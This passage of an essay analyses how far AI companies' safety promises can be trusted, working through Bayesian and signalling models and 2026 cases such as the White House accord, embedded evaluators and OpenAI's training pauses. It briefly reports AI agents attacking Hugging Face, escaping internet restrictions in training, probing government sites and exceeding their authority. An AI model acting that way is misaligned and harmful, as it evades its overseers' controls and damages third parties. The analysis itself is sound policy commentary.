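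OpenAI's reply is partly right. In the announcement, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute", so the team's share of computing power doesn't show how much the company devoted to controlling superhuman systems in total. But OpenAI promised the 20% for that purpose, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would therefore change the promise.

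After Leike left, OpenAI's leaders said they would concentrate on testing models under development rather than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. That makes it less likely that other teams were quietly using the missing share for its original purpose. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* describes the reorganisation more charitably, as moving the researchers into OpenAI's wider research arm instead of keeping them apart, but the move doesn't show that they got the chips.

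OpenAI probably broke its promise as most readers would have understood it, but we can't be certain because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI has not published its figures. The company could settle much of the dispute by releasing them.

### What one breach shows about an imaginary firm

Suppose an observer is sure that a firm broke a costly safety promise. The following example is purely illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates for OpenAI or any other company. The firm is one of three kinds:

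- A steadfast firm means its promises and nearly always keeps them.
- A yielding firm also means them, but often gives way to competition.
- A firm that pledges for show wants the credit and keeps a promise only when that happens to suit it.

The observer starts with probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 for the three kinds, and thinks they break such promises with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Ideally the observer would base these figures on the records of comparable companies. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of a breach and adding the results gives the overall chance of a breach:

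0.30 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.51

When the firm breaks its promise, Bayes' rule divides each part of this sum by the total. The probability that the firm is steadfast falls to 0.03/0.51, or 0.06. The probability that it is yielding becomes 0.30/0.51, or 0.59, and the probability that it pledges for show becomes 0.18/0.51, or 0.35.

If the next promise is about as costly and the firm has not changed, the chance that it will break that one too is

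0.06 × 0.1 + 0.59 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68

The breach nearly rules out a steadfast firm but does much less to separate the other two kinds. A firm that pledges for show is only 1.5 times as likely to break a promise as a yielding firm (0.9/0.6). So the observer should rely on the firm less but still think it probably meant what it said.

### Announcing a breach or hiding it

How a firm behaves after breaking a promise is also evidence. Suppose the chance that it announces and explains the breach is 0.8 if it is steadfast, 0.6 if it is yielding, and 0.2 if it pledges for show. The table gives the results, rounded to two decimal places.

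| | Before the breach | After the breach | If the firm announces and explains it | If the firm stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yielding | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| For show | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Chance of another breach | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If the firm announces the breach, the probability that it pledges for show ends up at 0.15, lower than before it broke its promise, but the chance of another breach rises from 0.51 to 0.60. The observer therefore has less reason to rely on the firm, even though it is more likely to be sincere. This happens because most of the probability lost by "steadfast" has gone to "yielding", and yielding firms are sincere but break most of their costly promises.

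A customer and a journalist should therefore respond differently to the same announcement. The customer should make other arrangements, because the firm is more likely than not to break its next promise. The journalist, however, has less reason to call the firm dishonest than before the breach.

A company can also become more reliable as it becomes less sincere. Its managers may stop believing in safety reports, for example, but produce them more consistently because a new law fines companies that don't.

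Announcements lose their value as evidence if firms learn that observers reward them. Suppose firms that pledge for show become as likely as yielding firms to announce a breach, with a probability of 0.6. An announcement then leaves the probability that the pledge was for show at about 0.35, where it stood after the breach.

A firm's silence about a broken commitment is harder to interpret when the firm denies breaking it. OpenAI told the senators that it was upholding its promise. If the computing shortfall was a breach, that answer is worse than silence, because it misstates what happened. If OpenAI sincerely held one of the looser readings of the promise, it had nothing to announce. Observers therefore can't treat its failure to confess as further evidence of a breach without assuming there was one.

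### When the promise itself is in doubt

In the British dispute, observers didn't know whether the companies had promised early access. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a firm made such a promise, and that a firm of any kind that made no promise would withhold its model 70% of the time. The chance that a steadfast firm withholds its model is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.66 for a yielding firm and 0.78 for one that pledges for show.

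These chances are much closer together than 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the observer learns less. After the firm withholds its model, the probability that it pledges for show rises from 0.20 to 0.25 rather than 0.35, and the chance that it will break its next promise rises from 0.51 to 0.56. The newsletter could have drawn a similar conclusion after amending its account. Even a weak signal is useful, particularly to a government deciding whether to get the next agreement in writing.

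### Observers who agree on the facts

Two people can agree on every fact about a breach and still judge the firm differently because they started with different expectations. The table shows this for three observers, using the same chances of a breach for each.

| Observer | Starting probabilities (steadfast, yielding, for show) | Chance of a breach beforehand | "For show" after a breach | Chance of another breach |
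|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| The observer above | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Critic | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

After the breach, the supporter's and the critic's estimates of whether the firm will keep its next promise are 24 points apart, down from 38, but their estimates of its sincerity are 50 points apart, up from 45. The breach makes both much less confident that the firm is steadfast, but it is weak evidence for choosing between "yielding" and "for show", which they disagreed about from the start.

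Further breaches would change the supporter's mind, but slowly. She starts out thinking the firm is seven times as likely to be yielding as to be pledging for show, and each breach multiplies the odds of "for show" by only 1.5. It would take five independent breaches, with no kept promises in between, before she thought "for show" was more likely.

Evidence about what happened inside the firm would resolve the disagreement faster. In the OpenAI case, five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence. A sixth said the problems had been there from the start. If the company supplied the computing power at first and stopped after a power struggle, it looks more like a firm that meant its commitment but later yielded. If it never planned to supply it, the commitment is more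 likely to have been for show.

According to the New Yorker, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. This would suggest that at least one senior manager had not expected OpenAI to keep it. We can't tell from this whether the people who approved the promise knew in July 2023 that it was unrealistic or had not done the calculations. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it reserved the better hardware for work that made money.

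People with the same starting probabilities can also disagree about what different firms would do. Suppose one observer thinks that lawyers tell every company to keep quiet about a breach, so that all three kinds of company announce it only a fifth of the time. Silence then doesn't help distinguish between them, so the probability of "for show" stays at 0.35. Someone who uses the chances given earlier puts it at 0.53. The two would do better to find out how often sincere companies stay silent than to keep arguing about this company.

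### Several breaches with one cause

Multiplying the effects of several breaches assumes that the breaches are independent once we know what kind of firm it is. Suppose the firm breaks three promises: to publish a report, to hire testers and to fund a safety team. An observer who treats these breaches as independent puts the probability that the firm's stated goals are for show at 0.57. But if it broke all three promises because the finance director cut one budget, they are closer to a single breach, and the figure should stay near 0.35, which means the firm is still probably sincere.

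The later breaches can still have some value as evidence. If the firm had a year to restore the budget after missing its report and chose not to, its failure to hire testers is partly a new decision.

Breaches at different companies can share a cause too. The newsletter treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as three examples of companies putting business first. People at the laboratories had mentioned business concerns, including possible leaks of trade secrets and slower releases. But the institute was also new, and had published its approach to testing only in February 2024, a month before Anthropic released Claude 3. If the institute and the companies had not yet worked out how to share unreleased models securely, that one difficulty could explain much of what happened at all three.

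Reports can also depend on each other. Tech Brew and thezvi both wrote about the figure of 1% to 2%, but both took it from the New Yorker, so they add nothing to its reliability. The New Yorker's four sources are more useful because they offered a figure that Kahn's article did not contain, but some of them may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier. The team had only about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, and Kahn's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many separate witnesses there are.

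### Counting the promises a company kept

A list of only a company's broken promises is a biased sample of its conduct. Suppose the imaginary firm made ten similar and independent promises, broke two and kept eight. An observer who hears only about the two breaches puts the chance of the firm breaking its next promise at 0.74, while one who hears about all ten promises puts it at 0.14 and is over 90% sure that the firm is steadfast.

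Kept promises are especially good evidence against the suspicion that a firm pledges for show. A yielding firm keeps four costly promises in ten and a firm that pledges for show keeps only one, so one kept promise cuts the odds of "for show" against "yielding" to a quarter. Three broken promises multiply those odds by about 3.4. In this example, one kept promise therefore outweighs three broken ones as evidence about sincerity, but it does much less to restore confidence that the firm will keep its word.

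This works only if the promises are similar. Publishing eight blog posts on schedule is a poor guide to whether a company will delay its most profitable product. Supporters can bias the sample by including promises that were very easy to keep, and critics can bias it by including only broken ones. Both should decide which promises to count before they look up whether the company kept them.

A fair account of how companies have dealt with the British institute would also include later cooperation. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute released its findings six days after the announcement. Providing this access counts in Anthropic's favour, but Anthropic had decided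 not to release Mythos to the public because of its hacking abilities. The testing therefore did not delay a public launch, and much of the 2024 dispute was about whether companies would accept such a delay.

### When old evidence goes out of date

A company's past conduct is evidence about its future only so far as the same people, rules and incentives still decide what it does. Suppose that after the breach the imaginary firm gets a new chief executive, and the observer thinks there is a 40% chance that this has made it effectively a new firm, for which the starting probabilities apply again. The chance that it will break its next promise is then

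0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.51 ≈ 0.61

The old breach still counts, but less. If the new firm is worse than the old one, the observer should use a figure higher than 0.51.

How long a broken commitment remains good evidence depends on what caused the breach. Kahn's sources said Murati was among those who decided to refuse the team's requests for chips, and she left OpenAI in 2024. If she was mainly responsible for the refusals, they are now a poor guide to what the company will do. But her departure changed little if the priorities came from Altman, who still runs OpenAI, or from competition for customers. OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in October 2025 may even have increased the pressure to use its chips for products.

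A new law can also make a company's record out of date. OpenAI made its promise about computing power when breaking it carried no legal penalty. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so judging them by their conduct in 2023 may underestimate how reliably they now keep the promises in those frameworks. That conduct is still a fair guide to promises made in a blog post, which the law may not cover.

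Kept promises become outdated as evidence in the same way broken ones do. A supporter who dismisses a breach because it happened under previous management can't give the company full credit for promises that management kept.

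## When promises and costly acts are good evidence

When a company's record is too old or too short to rely on, observers have to judge a new promise, or a dramatic act such as halting a project, largely on its own. Economists have studied when to believe someone who gains from being believed, and when an expensive act is better evidence than a statement.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that nothing enforces. It can still be informative. For example, a taxi driver can believe the address a passenger gives because she would gain nothing by naming the wrong one.

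*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the hearer doesn't, and a hearer who then makes a decision that affects them both. It shows that when the two only partly want the same thing, the speaker in effect reveals only which part of the range of possibilities the truth lies in.

Suppose a regulator must decide how many days to delay an AI model's release, from 0 to 100. The model's danger score is the number of days the regulator would choose if it knew everything, and every score is equally likely. The company knows the score and wants a delay ten days shorter than the score. If the regulator believed exact scores, a company with a score of 60 would report 50. Once the regulator learned to add ten, the company would subtract more, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the reported numbers.

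A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and the boundary between them is x. After hearing "low", the regulator chooses the middle of the lower range, x/2, and after "high" it chooses (x + 100)/2. A company exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between these delays, or companies near the boundary would switch to the other word. The delay it wants, x − 10, must therefore lie halfway between them:

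x − 10 = ½ × [x/2 + (x + 100)/2] = x/2 + 25, and therefore x = 70

Saying "low" then brings a delay of 35 days, and saying "high" brings a delay of 85 days. A company with a score of 50 wants 40 days, so it truthfully says "low". A company with a score of 80 wants 70 days, so it truthfully says "high", because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is. Repeating the calculation for other gaps shows how quickly the information disappears.

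| How much shorter a delay the company wants | The most levels of danger it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| No shorter | Any exact score |
| 1 day | 7 |
| 5 days | 3 |
| 10 days | 2 |
| 25 days or more | 1, so the regulator learns nothing |

These are upper limits, because a regulator can always ignore what the company says, which leaves the company no reason to choose its words carefully. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that complete honesty is possible when both sides want the same outcome, and that talk is useless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

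The same company can therefore deserve belief on one subject and not on another. An AI company has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, so even an unsupported statement that it takes theft seriously is some evidence that it does. Its interests differ most from the public's when safety means delaying a profitable release, so an unsupported promise of caution is much weaker evidence in that case.

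This model assumes that lying carries no penalty, which is seldom quite true for companies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and models in which people can keep quiet but can't lie at the other. A company's claims about its compliance with California's SB 53 are somewhere between the two, because a misleading claim can bring a fine.

### Trust built on small matters

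People usually trust a company more after it has kept several promises. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered cases where someone's motives are uncertain and only their conduct can reveal them. An adversary then has a reason to earn valuable trust by behaving well for a while, and to betray that trust when the gain is large enough.

Suppose being trusted is worth $50 million to a company in later contracts. If the company cares only about profit, it will keep any promise that costs less than that.

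| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Company that cares about safety | Company that cares only about profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | $1 million | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Pay for outside tests | $5 million | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Delay a launch by a month | $40 million | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Delay a launch by six months | $300 million | Keeps it | Breaks it |

An observer who sees the company keep the first three promises learns nothing about whether it will keep the fourth. Even a hundred punctual safety reports would not help, because both kinds of company in the table would publish them. In practice, even a company that cares about safety might refuse to lose $300 million, which is another reason not to infer that a company will make large sacrifices because it has made small ones.

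The pretence works only if observers are unsure what the company wants. If everyone knew that it cared only about profit and would make exactly ten promises, they would expect it to break the tenth, when it no longer needed their trust. Keeping the ninth would then gain it nothing, so it would break that one too, and so on back to the first. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how a small amount of doubt about what the players want can change this. If observers think a company might be benevolent, it has something to gain by behaving as if it were.

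In Sobel's theory, a company with bad motives behaves well as long as the relationship is worth more to it than any single betrayal, which is enough for a customer who cares about reliability. But the company may betray its customers if doing so becomes unusually profitable or their future trust loses its value. A company close to bankruptcy has little future to protect. An AI company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead of everyone else might also stop caring what its customers thought.

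### Acts that only some companies can afford

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a company that lacked the quality the act signals. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s, using education as his example. If able people find a degree easier to get, employers can learn something about a graduate's ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

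Suppose a company would gain $100 million in contracts if customers believed it was careful, and it can invite outside inspectors to examine everything it does. Inspection would cost a careful company $40 million in staff time and minor repairs. It would cost a careless one $130 million, because it would have to fix the serious faults the inspectors found. Inviting inspectors would therefore gain the careful company $60 million and lose the careless one $30 million, so only the careful company does it.

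The invitation to inspect is good evidence that a company is careful as long as the gain from being believed is more than a careful company would lose by being inspected and less than a careless one would lose. Small changes in these amounts can make the invitation useless as evidence.

| Situation | Careful company's profit from inspection | Careless company's profit from inspection | What the invitation shows |
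|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $60 million | −$30 million | The company is careful |
| Contracts are worth $150 million | $110 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| The company may censor the report, which cuts a careless company's cost to $80 million | $60 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| Inspection costs every company $90 million | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |

In the last row, inspection costs a careful company more than twice as much as before and is still worthless as evidence. The difference in cost between the two kinds of company matters more than the amount. When a company has given up a lot, it therefore helps to ask whether a company with worse motives would have given up the same.

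The real cost of an act can be hard to judge. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) argued in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a company may rationally lose money fighting its first competitor because the reputation it gains deters later ones. Likewise, a careless AI company might turn down one lucrative contract to win ten others.

### What makes a commitment informative

A company that wants the credit for a promise but doesn't care about its purpose has three options. It can keep the promise, at a cost of C. It can break the promise and hope nobody notices, which costs it pF on average, where p is the chance of being caught and F is everything it would then lose, including fines and customers. Or it can withdraw the promise, which costs it R through embarrassment and lost goodwill. It will keep the promise only if C is smaller than both pF and R.

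Suppose keeping a promise means delaying a launch, which would cost a company $40 million. If it breaks the promise, it has a 50% chance of being caught and losing $100 million. Breaking the promise therefore costs $50 million on average, so the company would rather keep it. But if the company can withdraw the promise for $10 million, it will do that instead, even if the loss from being caught doubles. If withdrawing cost $60 million, the company would keep the promise.

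To be good evidence, a promise has to be precise, because a company that breaks a vague one can usually argue that it kept its word. Outsiders need a way to check whether the company kept the promise, or there is almost no chance of catching a breach. Breaking the promise has to carry a penalty, and revising it has to be difficult, for example because an outside body must approve the change.

These four features make a promise more reliable, whether or not the company is sincere. Observers can learn about sincerity only when keeping the promise would leave the company worse off than breaking or withdrawing it. If the company still keeps the promise, it probably has some other reason to value it.

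### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

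Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also specifies no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide for itself what counts as "robust" controls.

The signatories did say that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. If they believed this would happen, the prospect of legislation would be an indirect penalty for failure. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But Trump has opposed new safety rules and wants the companies to police themselves, so the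 threat of legislation is weak for now.

The promises became more precise on 3 December, when officials met the companies and announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim to" have the board committee meet by that later date, so the meeting is not a firm commitment. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be harder to find out whether the auditor could see anything important.

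### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much too early in development for tests of a finished model to have caught it. Apollo stands to gain if AI companies bring in outside evaluators, but the attack did come from OpenAI's internal testing.

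Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory they have other significant business with. By that standard, Accenture was a poor choice, regardless of the quality of its work.

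The next appointment was better. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell works for a security company, but he is probably right that six people can examine only a sample of what Anthropic does.

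OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

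Rights like these make it easier for a careless company to invite inspectors, as in the third row of the signalling table. The invitation still has some value as evidence, because Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions and when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. A report with many such remarks would itself be informative.

Altman's pledge of full access had no deadline, so outsiders have to guess whether OpenAI is keeping it. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it has not clearly broken the pledge. But it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a possible retreat.

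OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI denied this. If they are right, employees will probably tell evaluators less than they know, and evaluators will learn less from their access than the contracts suggest. Publishing the messages and the rules would help show who is right.

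What evaluators find through their access also has to affect the company's decisions. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight. The pledges will first be seriously tested when an evaluator finds a problem that would be expensive to fix.

### California's law and the support for Illinois's

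SB 53 is the only one of these commitments with a penalty known to the public in advance. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Lawfare. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for them. If a company would lose $40 million by delaying a launch as its safety framework requires, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait, and it can usually rewrite the framework before launching. But if it were found to have broken the law, it might lose much more money from customers leaving and later lawsuits.

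| Commitment | Precision | Outside verification | Penalty for a breach | Cost of revision | Tested under pressure by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Low at first, better since officials announced dates | By auditors the companies choose | None in law | Low | No, the first deadline is 31 December |
| Anthropic's pledge on evaluators | Moderate: employee-like access, but no settled standard for its scope | METR has access and will publish its results | Criticism and lost trust | Some embarrassment | Barely, since METR's access began in October |
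| OpenAI's pledge on evaluators | Low: the same promise, with no date for full access | Four evaluators have more limited access | Criticism and lost trust | Some embarrassment | Barely, since the agreements date from November |
| SB 53 | Depends on the framework each company writes | Published frameworks and reports, plus state enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation | Low for a framework, high for the law itself | Partly: a watchdog alleges violations by OpenAI, which says it complied |

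Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315, another transparency bill, as it had backed SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Rules that make companies publish their safety practices mainly raise the chance that someone will notice a breach. They do much less to stop a company that is willing to be seen breaking its word, or that promises very little.

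A company's support for a bill is separate evidence from the bill itself. Supporting SB 315 committed Anthropic to little that was new if it already published most of what such a law would require. Amodei has since argued that transparency is not enough, and has called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Such an agency could cost Anthropic a great deal, but asking for one carries little risk while the federal government opposes new rules. Critics may suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. The $500 million threshold counts against that suspicion, although Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden.

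### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training, which is more expensive than signing a document. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

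On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government sites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authority.

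The cost is hard to estimate because OpenAI could still sell its existing models. If each delayed model would have raised revenue by 10%, a two-week delay would cost about 0.4% of a year's revenue, and a three-month delay 2.5%. Press reports of OpenAI's annual revenue ranged from $40 billion in August to $70 billion in late September, so the loss would be roughly $150 million to $270 million for two weeks and $1 billion to $1.75 billion for three months. The 10% and the three months are guesses, and 10% is probably too high for GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers could buy GPT-6 Astra instead.

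Other effects could easily be larger. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September, so OpenAI risked losing customers while it waited. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A 1% change in that valuation would be $14 billion, many times the lost sales. The pauses were very expensive if they worried investors, but they may have made OpenAI money if they prevented another scandal.

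Security concerns explain the pauses well, since even a company that cared only about profit would hesitate to continue a training run after its agents had escaped and attacked another business. Liability is also a plausible motive, because a company that had carried on as normal would have looked much worse in court. A senator opened an investigation in September, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry, and California sued in November.

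A desire for publicity fits the timing of the public pauses, but it explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because outsiders did not know about the internal tests when OpenAI made that decision. OpenAI might still have withheld the model for an ordinary commercial reason, as a faulty product, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority on their computers.

OpenAI may also have wanted to keep employees who were worried about safety. Little public evidence supports this explanation, and the dismissals in October count slightly against it, though OpenAI gave a different reason for them.

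The August pause is weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety first, because most companies would probably have stopped after such an attack. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, since OpenAI acted on its own tests before a public release could do damage. Neither decision shows what OpenAI would do if a model were good enough to sell but the safety staff still wanted six more months before releasing it.

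### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about promises it wanted to keep in force. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic then asked for two exceptions in negotiations over the department's use of its Claude models. It would not allow the models in fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models too unreliable, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

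On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Four days later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products too. In May Hegseth's department announced agreements with eight other AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes this as a historic step.

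Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

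On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that the second law didn't require bad motives. The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate while lives were at stake.

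That ruling is about reliability, and it makes some sense from the Pentagon's point of view. A supplier that will sincerely refuse certain requests is less dependable for a customer who may want to make them. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment.

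Anthropic asked the court on 15 October to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in a filing five days later. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards, which they called "the hallmark of pretext". The order of events is some evidence that the government had an ulterior motive, but officials can also announce a well-founded decision before they finish the paperwork. In mid-November the challenge was still open.

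### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract itself was a small part of the cost. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Losing all $200 million in one year would cut that by about 0.3%, although the share would have been larger in February, when revenue was lower.

The designation threatened much more, because it reached companies that do business with the government. If 3% of Anthropic's revenue came from agencies and contractors, and it lost half of that revenue, the loss would be about $1 billion a year. Those percentages are invented to show the scale. Harris and Cho report that contractors became more cautious, but also that public use of Claude surged. If that surge added 1.5% to revenue, it would offset the loss.

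In June the government also restricted exports of two Anthropic models for 18 days, though this may have been unrelated to the dispute. The losses Anthropic expected when it refused are better evidence of its motives than the losses it eventually suffered. It must have expected to lose the contract, and it kept defending its limits after the government imposed the much larger penalty.

Fear of blame is a plausible reason for the limit on weapons. Anthropic said its models were not reliable enough, and no supplier wants its product to kill the wrong people. Fear of blame explains the limit on surveillance less well, because Anthropic's objection there was about rights rather than malfunctions.

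A public fight over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance suits Anthropic's image as the careful AI company, so critics can also explain its conduct as a bid for publicity. But that would have been a risky way to seek it. Eight other companies reached agreements with the Pentagon, which suggests that most of the industry expected to profit more by accepting its business, though their terms may have differed from those Anthropic rejected.

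Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its staff. Many people join the company because they worry about AI, and some might have resigned if it had given in. If so, hiring them has made the company's limits harder to drop and therefore more reliable, even if its executives would gladly drop them.

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic refused before any known disaster involving these uses, under pressure from a powerful customer, and kept its position for months when giving in might have ended the dispute. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, but would have been less likely to.

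The evidence is also narrow. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and its objection to autonomous weapons covered only "today's" models. In the same month as the refusal, it withdrew its commitment to pause development. Its conduct towards the Pentagon shows that it will accept losses to defend two particular limits, but is much weaker evidence of whether it would delay a model that its competitors were about to match.

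### Profitable acts can still be sincere

Looking for the benefits in every good act can become unfair. A company that regularly loses money by behaving well may not survive, so if profit disproved sincerity, hardly any successful company could be sincere. In the signalling example, the careful company earned $60 million by inviting inspectors. The invitation was still good evidence that it was careful, because a careless company would have lost money by doing the same.

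People also act from more than one motive. A restaurant owner who throws away meat after the fridge breaks down may care about her customers and want to avoid a lawsuit. Avoiding a lawsuit would be reason enough on its own, so we learn little from the act about how much she cares, though it gives us no reason to think she doesn't.

Similarly, the growth in Claude's popularity doesn't show that Anthropic refused the Pentagon for publicity, and the risk of lawsuits doesn't show that OpenAI paused its training only to protect itself.

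Observers can learn more from decisions in which safety and profit clearly conflict. If a rival released a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra and customers didn't mind its faults, OpenAI would lose more by keeping Astra off the market. If a customer privately offered Anthropic a large contract for mass surveillance, refusing it would bring no good publicity. Outsiders might never hear about such an offer, but an embedded evaluator with access to the company's records could.

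## Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

In February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave up the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training or releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. Defenders replied that it had openly improved a policy it had always been free to revise.

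### The wording from 2023 to 2026

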